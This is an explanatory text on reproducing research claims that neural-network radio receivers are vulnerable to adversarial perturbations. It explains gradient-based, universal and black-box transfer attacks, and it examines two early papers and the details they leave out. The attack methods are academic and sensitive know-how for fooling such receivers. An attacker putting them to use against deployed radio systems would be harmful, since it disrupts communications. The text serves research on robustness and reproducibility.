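# Reproducing claims that neural networks in wireless communication are vulnerable to adversarial inputs

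## Neural networks in radios, adversarial inputs, and what it means to reproduce a result

A radio receiver turns a measured voltage into a decision, such as which message somebody sent or what kind of device is transmitting. Engineers traditionally do this with algorithms derived from mathematical models of signals and noise. Over the past decade researchers have also trained neural networks to do it, and since 2018 many papers have reported that these networks fail when an attacker adds a weak, deliberately designed signal, called an adversarial perturbation, to their input. To check such a report, a second team has to know which network it concerns, how the attacker built the perturbation, and how strong the perturbation was relative to the signal and the noise.

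### Two neural receivers

A transmitter sends data by varying the amplitude and phase of a wave at some carrier frequency. The receiver compares the incoming wave with two reference waves at that frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. Each time it takes a sample, it gets an in-phase part (I) and a quadrature part (Q), and this pair of numbers is called an IQ sample. If the pair is plotted as a point in a plane, the point's distance from the origin gives the amplitude and its angle gives the phase. Digital modulation schemes differ in the set of points, or constellation, that the transmitter may use. BPSK has two opposite points and carries one bit at a time, QPSK has four points on a circle, and 16-QAM has a grid of sixteen.

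Noise moves each received point away from where the transmitter put it. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise. Engineers state it in decibels (dB), which are ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio. At 10 dB the signal has ten times the power of the noise, at 0 dB the two are equal, and at -10 dB the signal has a tenth of the noise's power. An increase of 3 dB roughly doubles the ratio.

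A modulation classifier is a network that predicts a signal's modulation scheme from a stretch of IQ samples. A radio that shares spectrum can use one to work out who else is transmitting. Later attack papers targeted the design that O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy (2016) described in *Convolutional Radio Modulation Recognition Networks*. They simulated eleven kinds of signal, applied a model of oscillator drift, reflections and noise, and cut the result into windows of 128 IQ samples. Each window enters the network as a 2-by-128 grid of numbers. The network slides small learned filters along the samples and outputs eleven scores, the highest of which determines the label.

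This network makes mistakes even without an attacker, and its error rate depends heavily on SNR. At -6 dB, the classifiers that O'Shea and colleagues compared were right about half the time, give or take 20 percentage points. At +18 dB few errors remained, and no amount of training could remove some of those. For example, 8PSK has eight points on a circle and shares four of them with QPSK, so a short window of 8PSK may happen to contain only the shared points. An accuracy figure under attack therefore means little without the unattacked accuracy at the same SNR.

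The other running example is the channel autoencoder, which O'Shea and Hoydis (2017), in *An Introduction to Deep Learning for the Physical Layer*, built by replacing both ends of a radio link with neural networks. Their best-known version sends one of 16 messages (four bits) in seven uses of the channel, which they write as (7,4). It works in this order:

1. The message *s* enters the encoder as a list of sixteen numbers, a one in position *s* and zeros elsewhere.
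2. The encoder turns the list into seven numbers, *x*, and scales them to a fixed total energy. These are the transmitted signal.
3. The channel adds random noise *n*, so that the receiver gets *y = x + n*.
4. The decoder turns *y* into sixteen probabilities and picks the largest. Its choice is the estimate *ŝ*.

The simulated channel is a layer of the network, so training can adjust the encoder and decoder together until few messages are decoded incorrectly, without anyone specifying the code in advance. Success is measured by the block error rate (BLER), the probability that *ŝ* differs from *s*. By this measure, the trained (7,4) autoencoder, with 791 adjustable parameters, matched a standard textbook scheme that combines BPSK, a Hamming (7,4) code, which adds three check bits to every four data bits, and the best possible decoder for that code. Some work reports the bit error rate instead,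 as *Deep Learning Models for Physical Layer Communications* (2025) notes, but the two rates are not interchangeable, because a four-bit message with one wrong bit counts as a whole block error even though only a quarter of its bits are wrong.

A simulation only estimates the block error rate (BLER). With 100 observed errors, the standard error is about 10% of the estimate. If the true BLER is one in ten thousand, observing 100 errors takes about a million transmitted blocks. Two teams that simulate far fewer blocks can get visibly different curves from identical networks.

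### How an attacker designs a perturbation

Strictly, an adversarial perturbation is the smallest added signal that changes the network's output. "Smallest" normally refers to the Euclidean length ‖*p*‖ of the perturbation *p*, because the square of that length is the energy needed to transmit it. For the autoencoder, the attacked input is *y = x + n + p*, and the attacker looks for the shortest *p* that makes the decoder *g* make an error.

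Papers differ in what they count as a successful attack. Ho, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications*, require the decoder's output under attack to differ from the transmitted message. Sadeghi and Larsson (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks Against End-to-End Autoencoder Communication Systems*, require it to differ from what the decoder would have output without the attack. The two definitions agree whenever the decoder would have been correct without the attack. If noise had already caused an error, a perturbation of zero counts as a success under the 2026 definition, while the 2019 definition requires a nonzero perturbation and would include one that happens to correct the error. This difference hardly matters at high SNR but can noticeably shift an average at low SNR, so anyone rerunning an attack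 has to know which inputs the original paper counted.

Most experiments instead fix a power budget and measure how many errors the attacker can cause within it. Ho and colleagues write this as finding the *p* that maximises BLER subject to ‖*p*‖² staying below a limit, and they point out that nobody can in general solve it exactly. The error rate changes abruptly as *p* changes and also depends on random noise, so every practical attack is a search that may miss the best perturbation. A successful search proves that a damaging perturbation exists, but a failure may be due to either a robust network or a poor search.

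The simplest search is the one-step gradient method. Training relies on a loss, a number that is large when the network gives the right answer a low probability, and on the gradient of that loss, which tells how each small change would raise or lower it. During training the gradient guides changes to the network's weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the input. Close to the input *x* the loss behaves almost like a straight line,

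L(x + p) ≈ L(x) + p · ∇L(x),

and among all perturbations of a given length ε, the one that raises this approximation most points along the gradient:

p = ε ∇L(x) / ‖∇L(x)‖.

To make the classifier give a particular wrong answer, such as labeling a QPSK signal as 16-QAM, an attacker instead computes the loss for that wrong label and steps in the direction that lowers it.

The straight-line approximation is good only near *x*, so the direction may be a bad one after a long step. The iterated form takes a short step, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and steps again, shrinking the total perturbation whenever it exceeds the permitted length. This takes more computation but usually finds more damaging perturbations for the same power. Ho and colleagues search without gradients. They keep a population of candidate perturbations, recombine and alter them at random, and retain those that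 cause the most decoding errors.

All this assumes that the attacker can compute with the target network. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and every weight. For radio attacks, the white-box setting usually also includes perfect timing, so that each element of the perturbation lands on the intended element of the signal. A real adversary is unlikely to have all of this. Ho and colleagues therefore present their white-box results as a benchmark with full knowledge, and do not claim that an attacker in the field would have it. A white-box experiment is still the natural place to start checking, because if the attack fails, lack of knowledge cannot be the cause.

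A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the target network. In image recognition, such an attacker can often query the target and study its outputs. Adesina, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data*, observe that a wireless attacker generally cannot do this, because the attacker cannot see the receiver's classifications. The attacker therefore usually trains a substitute network on the same task, designs a perturbation against it with full knowledge of that network, and transmits the perturbation at the real target. The attacker hopes that the attack transfers, meaning that what fools one network also fools another.

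An attack built on a substitute network often transfers to the target, but this has to be tested and depends on how alike the two networks are. Adesina and colleagues cite work in which attacks on networks that take signals as a sequence in time did not necessarily transfer to networks that take them as a spectrum of frequencies. They also note that an attacker who collects training data over the air gets it through a different channel from the target's, which makes the substitute imperfect from the start. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the general taxonomy of attacks by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also covers white-box attacks, black-box attacks and transferability under separate headings.

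The attacker may also not know the signal currently in the air. The gradient formula above needs *x*, but by the time an attacker has received *x* and computed a perturbation, the transmission of *x* has ended. A universal perturbation avoids this problem because it is one fixed signal meant to cause errors whatever the input is. An attacker can build it beforehand by going through many sample inputs and accumulating small changes that cause an error on each. "Universal" refers only to the inputs, and Ho and colleagues note that the same perturbation need not cause an error under every draw of the channel noise.

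### Why this differs from jamming

A jammer who transmits enough random noise will defeat any receiver, neural or not, so a paper on adversarial perturbations has to show more than that interference causes errors. A designed perturbation differs from random noise because its direction is chosen to cause errors.

Suppose a classifier's decision boundary is a flat surface in *d* dimensions, and an input lies at distance 1 from it. A perturbation perpendicular to the boundary needs a length of only 1 to reach it. A perturbation in a random direction has only about 1/√*d* of its length perpendicular to the boundary, so random noise needs a length of order √*d*, and therefore about *d* times the energy of the perpendicular perturbation. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) compares the shortest perturbation in any direction with the shortest in a random direction, and *Robustness of classifiers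 to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the √*d* scaling for linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

For a modulation classifier with 128 IQ samples, *d* is 256, and a designed perturbation has an advantage of about 24 dB over a random one. For the (7,4) autoencoder, *d* is 7 and the advantage is about 8.5 dB. These figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best, because trained networks have curved boundaries and the derivation leaves out constant factors. They suggest that a classifier with a long input window gives the attacker a larger advantage than a short-block autoencoder does, and that an effect measured on one is unlikely to be the same size on the other.

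They also show that a vulnerability claim needs a control experiment in which random noise of the same power as the adversarial perturbation is applied to the same network at the same SNR. Without that control, a fall in accuracy may be no more than ordinary jamming would cause.

### Measuring the strength of an attack

"Weak" needs a number. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, introduced the two ratios that much of the later literature uses. The perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) is the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the wanted signal, and the perturbation-to-noise ratio (PNR) is the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the noise. Multiplying PSR by SNR cancels the signal power and leaves PNR. In decibels the multiplication becomes a sum:

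PNR [dB] = PSR [dB] + SNR [dB].

At an SNR of 10 dB and a PSR of -10 dB, the PNR is 0 dB, which means the perturbation is exactly as strong as the noise. If the noise has power 1, the signal has power 10 and the perturbation, at a tenth of the signal's power, also has power 1. Sadeghi and Larsson call a perturbation nearly imperceptible when its PNR is at most 0 dB, reasoning that noise at least as strong as the perturbation hides it.

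The same PSR can describe quite different attacks, depending on the SNR. At an SNR of 0 dB, a PSR of -10 dB gives a PNR of -10 dB, so the perturbation has a tenth of the noise power. At an SNR of 18 dB, the same PSR gives a PNR of 8 dB, more than six times the noise power, and a receiver that monitored its noise level could plausibly notice. A paper that states PSR without SNR therefore omits information a second team needs to reproduce the attack. Both ratios refer to power at the receiver, so the power the attacker must transmit also depends on the distance to the receiver and whatever lies between them.

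Autoencoder papers commonly plot BLER against E_b/N_0, the energy per bit divided by the noise density, which is not the same as the SNR. In the set-up of O'Shea and Hoydis, the signal has unit power per channel use and the noise variance is 1/(2R · E_b/N_0), where R is the number of bits per channel use. With R = 4/7, the SNR is 0.6 dB higher than E_b/N_0, so their training value of 7 dB corresponds to an SNR of about 7.6 dB. Other papers count complex channel uses or normalise power differently, which changes the offset. Because BLER curves are steep, even half a decibel can matter, and an unnoticed offset of two or three decibels can look like a failed reproduction.

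### Repeat, reproduce, replicate

Scientists use "repeatable", "reproducible" and "replicable" loosely and sometimes in opposite senses. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that publishes computing research, defines them for the badges it puts on papers. In ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, a result is repeatable if researchers can reliably obtain it again themselves. It is reproducible if an independent group can obtain it with the authors' own artefacts, which are their code, data and other digital material. It is replicable if an independent group can obtain it with artefacts developed completely independently. Older papers may use the last two words the other way round, as ACM did until May 2020. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped them to match usage in other sciences.

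Suppose a paper reports that a perturbation at a PSR of -10 dB halves the accuracy of a modulation classifier. If the same team repeats the measurement and gets the same figure, the result did not depend on one noise draw or one selection of test signals. This test is easy to pass, but a universal perturbation built from a few random samples can fail it.

If another team reproduces the figure with the released code and weights, this confirms that the paper's numbers come from the published material, but the team also reproduces any mistakes in that material. For example, if a script averaged signal power over 128 complex samples but perturbation power over the 256 separate I and Q values, the reported PSR would be 3 dB too low, and everyone who ran the script would get the same wrong curve. In *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024)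 explain that, in general, using the same code and data makes agreement more likely, even when the result is wrong, while using new code and different data tests whether the finding holds more widely.

Replication would probably expose the faulty script, since a second team is unlikely to make the same mistake independently. However, a failed replication is harder to interpret than a failed reproduction. The original claim may be false, or the new team may have trained the network a little differently because the paper left out some detail. The original artefacts help to tell these apart, so a failed replication often leads to an attempt at reproduction.

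*Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), a version of ACM's badge rules that ACM has since replaced, sets a sensible standard for how closely reproduced results should match the originals. They should agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, and the differences should leave the paper's main claims unchanged. The tolerance thus depends on the claim. A shift of one decibel makes no substantive difference to a claim that a designed perturbation does as much damage as random noise ten decibels stronger, but it is enough to overturn a claim that a new attack beats an old one by one decibel.

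Semmelrock and colleagues use a finer division, in which two experiments may agree in outcome (the same numbers), in analysis (different numbers that support the same comparison), or only in interpretation (the same conclusion by another route). The autoencoder's match with the Hamming code has been reproduced in interpretation. *Learning Binary Autoencoder-Based Codes with Progressive Training* (2025) trained a (7,4) autoencoder restricted to sending bits, over a channel that flips some of them, and found almost the same BLER as the Hamming code with its best decoder. The channel differs from the one used in 2017, so the curves cannot coincide, but both experiments support the conclusion that training can find a code as good as Hamming's.

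### How far a claim reaches

The claim that neural receivers are vulnerable can be about at least three things: one trained network with particular weights, a training recipe, or neural receivers in general. A training recipe is the architecture, data and procedure used to train a network. It produces a different network each time someone runs it with a new training seed, the number that fixes the random choices.

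Networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds can respond differently to the same perturbation. O'Shea and Hoydis's smallest autoencoder, which sends two bits in two channel uses, learned the four points of QPSK "with some arbitrary rotation". Random noise is equally strong in all directions, so the rotation doesn't affect BLER. But a fixed perturbation has a direction, so its effect can depend on the rotation. If the four points lie on a circle of radius 1 at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees and there is no noise, a perturbation of length 0.8 along the positive I axis pushes the two left points across the vertical boundary, and the decoder misreads half of all messages. Another seed might rotate the constellation and the decoder's boundaries by 45 degrees. The same perturbation would then push no point across a boundary, and the decoder would read every message correctly.

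A second team that retrained this network and reused the published perturbation could conclude that the vulnerability had vanished. If it redesigned the perturbation for the new network it would find the old weakness at full strength. These are tests of different claims, one about a fixed signal and one about the recipe, and both may be worth running as long as the report keeps them apart. (A conventional QPSK receiver would suffer in the same way, incidentally, which is why a claim that neural receivers are *especially* fragile needs a conventional receiver as a comparison.)

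Evidence about a training recipe comes from using it to train several networks. Sadeghi and Larsson mention in a footnote to the 2019 letter that ten models with different weights showed the same trend. That is better evidence than a single model gives, but at the usual 95% level it is still compatible with up to a quarter of all training runs producing a network that resists the attack. Even a thousand seeds of one recipe would not establish a claim about neural receivers in general. That would take evidence from a range of architectures, tasks, datasets and channels, which no single paper can supply.

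Robustness is harder to establish than vulnerability at each of these levels. One working perturbation proves that a network is vulnerable under the stated conditions, and anyone with the weights can check this by adding the perturbation to the input. A network is robust only if no perturbation within the budget works, which failed attacks can never fully prove.

Claims of vulnerability and claims of robustness both guide what engineers build. If a reported vulnerability came from an error in the power calculation, or from one unlucky training run, the people who act on it will defend against the wrong thing. That can do harm, because training a network on perturbed inputs, the most common defence, can make it perform worse on ordinary signals. The harm from a mistaken claim of robustness comes later. An operator may install a receiver because published attacks failed against it, and then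 an attacker with a transmitter and a better search method finds an input that works.

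## Writing down the claim: two early papers as worked cases

Sadeghi and Larsson report in the abstract of their 2018 paper that extremely small perturbations can considerably reduce the performance of a network that classifies radio signals. Nobody can check this claim from the abstract alone, because it omits how small the perturbations are, how far performance falls, and what the attacker has to know. Most of these details are later in the paper, and a team that wants to test the claim starts by collecting them into one statement.

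Eight parts are enough to write down the claim. The *task* is what the network has to decide, and the *data* are the signals used to train and test it. The *network* is the architecture and training recipe. The *attacker's knowledge* is what the attacker knows about the weights, the signal being transmitted and its timing. The *power budget* is a PSR or PNR, with the corresponding SNR. The *metric* is how damage is measured, including which inputs it is averaged over. The *baseline* is what the attack has to outdo, such as random noise of equal power. The *scope* is the networks and conditions for which the claim is supposed to hold. The full claim has roughly this form: an attacker with this knowledge, adding a perturbation of this power to the input of this network, moves the metric from *a* to *b*, while the baseline moves it only to *c*, and the same should happen throughout the scope.

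*Toward Evaluating Adversarial Attacks* argues that differing assumptions make it hard to compare attacks on wireless systems accurately, and proposes its own criteria for doing so. The eight-part statement has a narrower use, which is to show, through the parts left blank, what the second team will have to guess.

Two papers by Sadeghi and Larsson, from 2018 and 2019, are good cases to practise on because much later work builds on them. As evidence about radio receivers, they are now only of historical interest, since both concern simulations of small networks from that time.

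### Case 1: a modulation classifier, 2018

The task is to identify which of eleven modulation schemes produced a window of 128 IQ samples. Sadeghi and Larsson used RML2016.10a, a public simulated dataset (with some flaws) that contains 220,000 such windows at 20 SNR levels from -20 to +18 dB. They used half for training and half for testing. The network is VT-CNN2, the convolutional classifier that accompanies the dataset and originated with O'Shea, Corgan and Clancy. Sadeghi and Larsson chose this dataset and network because anyone could download both.

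Their strongest attack designs a separate perturbation for every input *x*:

1. For each of the eleven labels, compute the gradient of the loss for that label at *x*, and scale it to length 1. A step against this gradient makes the label more probable.
2. Find by bisection how long the step has to be. Start with the interval from 0 to the largest permitted length and try the midpoint. If the classifier still gives the correct label, keep the upper half of the interval, and otherwise keep the lower half. Repeat until the interval is shorter than a chosen tolerance.
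3. Compare the eleven lengths and use the direction with the shortest.

This search tries eleven directions and uses only as much power as it needs, whereas the ordinary one-step gradient method uses the whole power budget in a single direction. It still takes little computation, since ten halvings fix the length to within a thousandth of the permitted maximum. It computes each gradient only once, at the unperturbed input, so it searches only along straight lines. Bisection also assumes that the label changes just once along each line. If a line leaves the correct region, re-enters it and leaves again, the search may miss the nearest crossing. The lengths it finds are therefore upper bounds on the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and the network may be more fragile than they suggest. If the search finds no perturbation within the limit that works, the pseudo-code still returns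 one of the maximum length, so each output needs a check before it counts as a success.

Sadeghi and Larsson plotted accuracy against PNR at three SNR levels. At all three, a perturbation about as strong as the noise could make the classifier wrong on every input. Perturbations one or more orders of magnitude weaker than the noise still lowered accuracy substantially. The attacker must know the weights, the timing and the exact received window, including its noise, so nobody could transmit this attack. The results measure how close the classifier's inputs lie to its decision boundaries.

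For an attacker who doesn't know the input, they built a universal perturbation. It starts from *N* sample inputs. For each, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the true label and scales it to length 1, which gives directions *g*₁ to *g*_N. The perturbation then points along the unit vector *v* that makes

Σᵢ (*g*ᵢ · *v*)²

as large as possible, in other words the direction that the gradients have most in common. A singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, delivers this vector in one step, and the attacker scales it to the permitted power. With 50 inputs at an SNR of 10 dB, this took 0.3 seconds on one graphics card. An earlier iterative method from image recognition took between 20 and 31 seconds and, on this dataset, also fooled the classifier less often.

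The squares in the sum are the same for *v* and -*v*, so the decomposition may return either, and software libraries differ in which one they return. The choice matters because a signal that pushes inputs towards an error may push them away from it if its sign is flipped. The pseudo-code doesn't specify which sign to use, so a team repeating the experiment carefully would try both.

The other detail is that Sadeghi and Larsson call *v* the first principal component, but their pseudo-code computes it without subtracting the average from the data. Many software packages subtract the average first, which can change the result. For the gradients (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, -0.6), the leading direction without subtraction is (1, 0), which both gradients share. Subtracting the average (0.8, 0) leaves (0, 0.6) and (0, -0.6), and the leading direction becomes (0, 1), along which the two gradients have opposite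 signs. A team that used a ready-made principal-component routine could therefore discard the shared direction that makes the attack work.

At a PSR of -10 dB, the universal perturbation halved the classifier's accuracy. The jamming control, Gaussian noise of the same power, did much less damage. If the accuracy curve was measured at the same 10 dB SNR as the timing table, a PSR of -10 dB is a PNR of 0 dB, and the paper's two headline results are for equally strong perturbations. Knowing the input would then let an attacker reduce the accuracy to zero instead of halving it. Part of that gap comes from the metric, because a fixed signal that drives every input to the same label still leaves one window in eleven correctly classified.

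Finally, they assumed the attacker knew neither the weights nor the timing. They built a universal perturbation against a substitute network quite unlike VT-CNN2 in design. The substitute was fully connected, with five hidden layers and about three million weights. They then shifted the perturbation circularly by a random amount (samples pushed off one end return at the other) and applied it to VT-CNN2. It did nearly as much damage as the white-box version. The circular shift is a reasonable model of unknown timing because, if an attacker repeatedly transmits the same 128 samples, any 128-sample window the receiver takes contains a circular shift of them.

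This attack is "black-box" in that the attacker doesn't know the model's weights, but *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) describes it as assuming knowledge of the entire training dataset. The paper also notes that Sadeghi and Larsson applied no channel model to the perturbations, so they arrive exactly as designed. A real attacker would have neither advantage, so the transfer result is optimistic from the attacker's point of view.

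The central claim is that one fixed perturbation at a PSR of -10 dB, designed with knowledge of the weights, halves the accuracy of VT-CNN2 on the test half of RML2016.10a, while Gaussian noise of equal power reduces it much less. This is much narrower than the claim that "deep-learning-based algorithms are extremely vulnerable". Sadeghi and Larsson acknowledged part of this gap by writing that they "conjecture" that other neural networks in the physical layer might have the same problem.

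### Case 2: a channel autoencoder, 2019

In their next paper, a 2019 letter, Sadeghi and Larsson tested the conjecture on a second task by attacking two (7,4) channel autoencoders. One is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made of fully connected layers, and the other is a convolutional neural network (CNN). Neither needs a dataset, because the simulation generates messages and noise as needed.

The 2019 letter describes its MLP as having the same structure as the autoencoder of O'Shea and Hoydis, but the tables in the two papers differ. In the 2017 design, seven channel uses carry seven real numbers. In the 2019 design they carry seven complex numbers, so the encoder outputs 14 values and the network has 1,022 adjustable parameters instead of 791. The first layer uses eLU activation instead of ReLU. The 2017 network has a fixed energy limit for every message, whereas the 2019 letter prescribes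 a limit on average power. These differences do not necessarily change the conclusion, but a team that reused the 2017 network, believing it was the same, would be attacking a different network.

The attacker cannot know which message is coming, so the perturbation is again universal. The search builds it up over ten rounds:

1. Pick a message at random, encode it, and add random noise and the current perturbation, which starts at zero.
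2. If the decoder gets the message right, use the gradient to find a further signal that would make it fail, and add this to the perturbation.
3. If the total exceeds the power budget, scale it back.

Ten random draws from 16 messages include about 7.6 different ones on average, so a typical run leaves out about half of the messages. Two runs against identical weights can produce different perturbations, one more effective than the other. Anyone reproducing the curve needs to know whether it shows one run, an average or the best of several.

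For the white-box attack on the MLP, Sadeghi and Larsson report that BLER rises by orders of magnitude even at small PSR, and rises more than it does under Gaussian jamming at the same PSR. They then used the MLP as the substitute and the CNN as the unknown target. To avoid needing synchronisation, they generated many perturbations, tested each after a random time shift, kept some, and extracted their common direction with the same kind of decomposition as in 2018. This attack also did more damage than jamming.

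The letter's most ambitious claim is that the classical approach is more robust than the autoencoder against both adversarial perturbations and jamming. Sadeghi and Larsson compared the CNN autoencoder with a conventional system that used BPSK, a Hamming (7,4) code and the best possible decoder. At a PSR of -6 dB, the black-box perturbation raised the autoencoder's BLER more than jamming did. For the conventional system, perturbation and jamming gave roughly the same BLER, and its BLER under jamming was lower than the autoencoder's.

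The adversarial comparison is uneven because the perturbation was designed against a neural network and then applied to the Hamming decoder. With BPSK symbols of +1 and -1, the closest codewords differ in three places and lie √12, or about 3.46, apart, so the decision boundary is 1.73 away. A perturbation at a PSR of -6 dB has a length of about 1.33 if all its power falls on the in-phase part, where BPSK carries its bits. In the right direction, it would cover about three quarters of the distance to the boundary for some messages, and noise would have to cover the rest. The experiment shows that a weakness of the autoencoder does not carry over to the conventional receiver. Testing that receiver against a perturbation designed for it would require a separate experiment.

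Sadeghi and Larsson report that the two systems have roughly equal BLER without an attack but visibly different BLER under jamming. This needs explaining, because Gaussian jamming is just more noise and should have the same effect as a lower E_b/N_0. At a PSR of -6 dB, spread evenly over the in-phase and quadrature parts, it caps the effective E_b/N_0 at about 8.4 dB however clean the channel is. Two systems with the same BLER curve without jamming must then also have the same curve with it. The two findings are consistent if the curves already diverge at low E_b/N_0. Otherwise, the jamming may have entered the two simulations differently, for instance if the conventional system received all of it on the in-phase part, or received only half of it. A second team can easily test this by checking whether each jammed curve matches the same system's unjammed curve at the correspondingly lower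 E_b/N_0.

The claim's scope depends largely on footnotes. For the ten models that showed the same trend, Sadeghi and Larsson write only that they "applied the same attack to them". They may have transmitted one perturbation to all ten networks, which would test that fixed signal, or searched for a new perturbation for each network, which would test the training recipe. In another footnote, they report similar results after changing the activation function, depth and width.

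Third, Sadeghi and Larsson write that changing the hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training, such as layer sizes and learning rate) is "not likely to change the conclusions", since neural networks are known to be inherently vulnerable. This is the weakest support in the letter. The works it cites for that vulnerability are about image recognition, where inputs have thousands of dimensions, and Sadeghi and Larsson remark that effective attacks are generally harder to find in as few dimensions as theirs. Other groups later tested their expectation by training the networks differently. The letter's conclusion is more cautious and leaves other channels, other code sizes, a wider set of hyperparameters and cleverer jammers to future work.

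### What the two texts leave open

Retraining either network from the text alone requires guesswork. For VT-CNN2, Sadeghi and Larsson give the architecture and the data split, but not the number of epochs (passes through the training data), batch size, learning rate or training seed. For the autoencoders, they name the Adam optimiser and the loss function, and refer to O'Shea and Hoydis's 2017 paper for the hyperparameters. If that reference is meant to cover the training procedure, it supplies a learning rate of 0.001 and a training E_b/N_0 of 7 dB. For the number of epochs, batch size and seed, O'Shea and Hoydis point to their source code.

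The training SNR matters because a network trained at low SNR can miss structure it would need at high SNR, as O'Shea and Hoydis observed. *End-to-End Deep Learning in Wireless Communication Systems* (2026), a tutorial review, recommends drawing training SNRs from a range, so that the autoencoder does not overfit to an idealised channel. It also gives 0.0001 to 0.01 as the practical range for learning rates, so if a paper omits the rate, a second team has a hundredfold range to search. A paper can report these settings in a sentence or two. Ho and colleagues, for example, state that they trained at an SNR of 1 dB for 1,000 epochs, in batches of 1,000, with an initial learning rate of 0.0003 that decays along a cosine curve.

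Omissions like these are common. *Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* (2025) reviewed defences built on generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of networks that train against each other. Of the 231 experiments it counted, only 16 reported repeated runs and only two reported random seeds.

The 2018 paper also doesn't explain how to separate the signal's power from the noise already in the RML2016.10a windows. Using the whole window's power as the signal power makes the perturbation too strong by 0.4 dB at an SNR of 10 dB, 3 dB at 0 dB and more than 10 dB at -10 dB. The 2019 letter has a similar ambiguity in its noise formula. Sadeghi and Larsson write the noise as complex, with variance 1/(2R · E_b/N_0). O'Shea and Hoydis use that variance for each real value and twice that for each complex value. The 2019 network works internally with real numbers, so Sadeghi and Larsson probably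 meant the variance of each of the 14 values. Taking the notation literally would halve the noise power and shift the whole BLER curve by 3 dB.

Neither paper reports error bars. If the halves of RML2016.10a are balanced, each SNR level has 5,500 test windows, and an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points, so more test windows would add little. We don't know how much the accuracy would vary with another training seed, or with another random choice of the *N* inputs used to compute the universal perturbation. For the autoencoder, even the sampling error is unknown, because the letter does not state how many blocks Sadeghi and Larsson simulated.

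The code fills some of these gaps. Sadeghi and Larsson released notebooks for both papers, along with extra simulations that vary the 2019 set-up. The notebooks may no longer run, but a reader can still look up a learning rate or a noise variance in them.

### The "least BLERs" rule

The pseudo-code in the 2019 preprint seems to contain a mistake. To make a perturbation that tolerates time shifts, the attacker generates a pool of candidates, shifts each at random, measures the BLER it causes on the substitute network and keeps a few. In the prose, Sadeghi and Larsson rank the candidates by the severity of the attack and keep the top ones, which makes sense because they want perturbations that still cause many errors after a shift. But in the pseudo-code, they select the candidates with the "least BLERs", which would keep the weakest ones.

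The mismatch between the prose and the pseudo-code may only be a writing error. The preprint has a similar one in its conclusion, which says the perturbations "decrease" BLER by orders of magnitude, while the abstract says they increase it. Ho and colleagues, who combine perturbations using the same decomposition, keep the most damaging one for each substitute network. Both points favour the prose over the pseudo-code, but they cannot establish which rule produced the published curves.

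Before calling it an error, a second team should therefore read the same step in the published version in *IEEE Communications Letters* and find the line in the notebook that sorts the pool. If the code keeps the largest BLERs, the mistake is only in the text and the results are unaffected. If it keeps the smallest, the reported attack is probably weaker than the intended one. The claim that autoencoders are vulnerable would still hold, but the curves would change, and so would any later comparison with them. Running the attack under both rules and comparing the results with the published curve is a useful cross-check if the other settings are known. The pseudo-code doesn't specify several of these, namely the size of the pool, the number of candidates to keep, the sign of the final vector and its scaling to the power budget.

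### Both claims, part by part

| Part | Modulation classifier, 2018 | Channel autoencoder, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Name one of 11 modulation schemes from 128 IQ samples | Decode one of 16 messages after seven complex channel uses |
| Data | RML2016.10a, half for training and half for testing | Random messages and Gaussian noise from a simulation |
| Network | VT-CNN2 | An MLP and a CNN autoencoder, with hyperparameters by reference to O'Shea and Hoydis |
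| Attacker's knowledge | Input-specific: weights, input and timing. Universal: weights and timing. Black-box: a substitute network and the training data | White-box: weights and timing. Black-box: a substitute autoencoder, no timing |
| Power budget | Input-specific: PNR around 0 dB. Universal: PSR of -10 dB | PSR of -6 dB in the comparison with the Hamming code; other values only in the plots |
| Metric and result | Accuracy: zero under the input-specific attack, halved under the universal one, similar damage from the black-box one | BLER: higher by orders of magnitude under the white-box attack; the black-box attack also beats jamming |
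| Baseline | No attack; Gaussian noise of equal power; an earlier universal method | Gaussian jamming at equal PSR; BPSK with a Hamming (7,4) code |
| Scope | One architecture on simulated data; other physical-layer networks as a conjecture | One code size over a Gaussian noise channel; ten trained models, in a footnote |
| Missing from the text | Epochs, batch size, learning rate, seed, error bars; SNR and *N* except for the timing table; how to compute signal power; sign of the universal perturbation | Training SNR except by reference; epochs, batch size, seed, error bars, number of simulated blocks; pool size, number kept and final scaling in the shift-tolerant attack |

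## Obtaining the data: shared radio datasets and their limits

To check Sadeghi and Larsson's 2018 attack, a team first downloads RML2016.10a. *Radio Machine Learning Dataset Generation with GNU Radio* (O'Shea and West, 2016) introduced this dataset as a common benchmark. O'Shea and West also released the code that generates it, but urged researchers to use the finished file so that results would stay comparable. Rerunning the code produces new random signals, and therefore a different dataset with the same name.

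Most published attacks on modulation classifiers use this file or its larger successor, RadioML 2018.01A. Researchers still use both datasets. *Efficient Automatic Modulation Classification for Next-Generation Wireless Networks* (2026), for example, trains and tests on them.

### Where the signals come from

O'Shea and West built RML2016.10a with GNU Radio, an open-source toolkit for software radio, in four steps:

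1. Choose something to transmit. The digital modulations carry the works of Shakespeare, scrambled so that all bit patterns are equally likely. The analogue ones carry the first episode of the podcast *Serial*.
2. Modulate it, with the same number of samples per symbol for every digital scheme, so that a network cannot separate the schemes by their speed.
3. Pass the signal through a simulated channel. The sample clock and the carrier frequency drift at random, reflections make the signal fade, and Gaussian noise sets the SNR.
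4. Cut out windows of 128 IQ samples at random times and scale each window to unit energy.

Eight of the 11 modulation schemes are digital and three are analogue. Each scheme has 1,000 windows at each of the 20 SNR levels.

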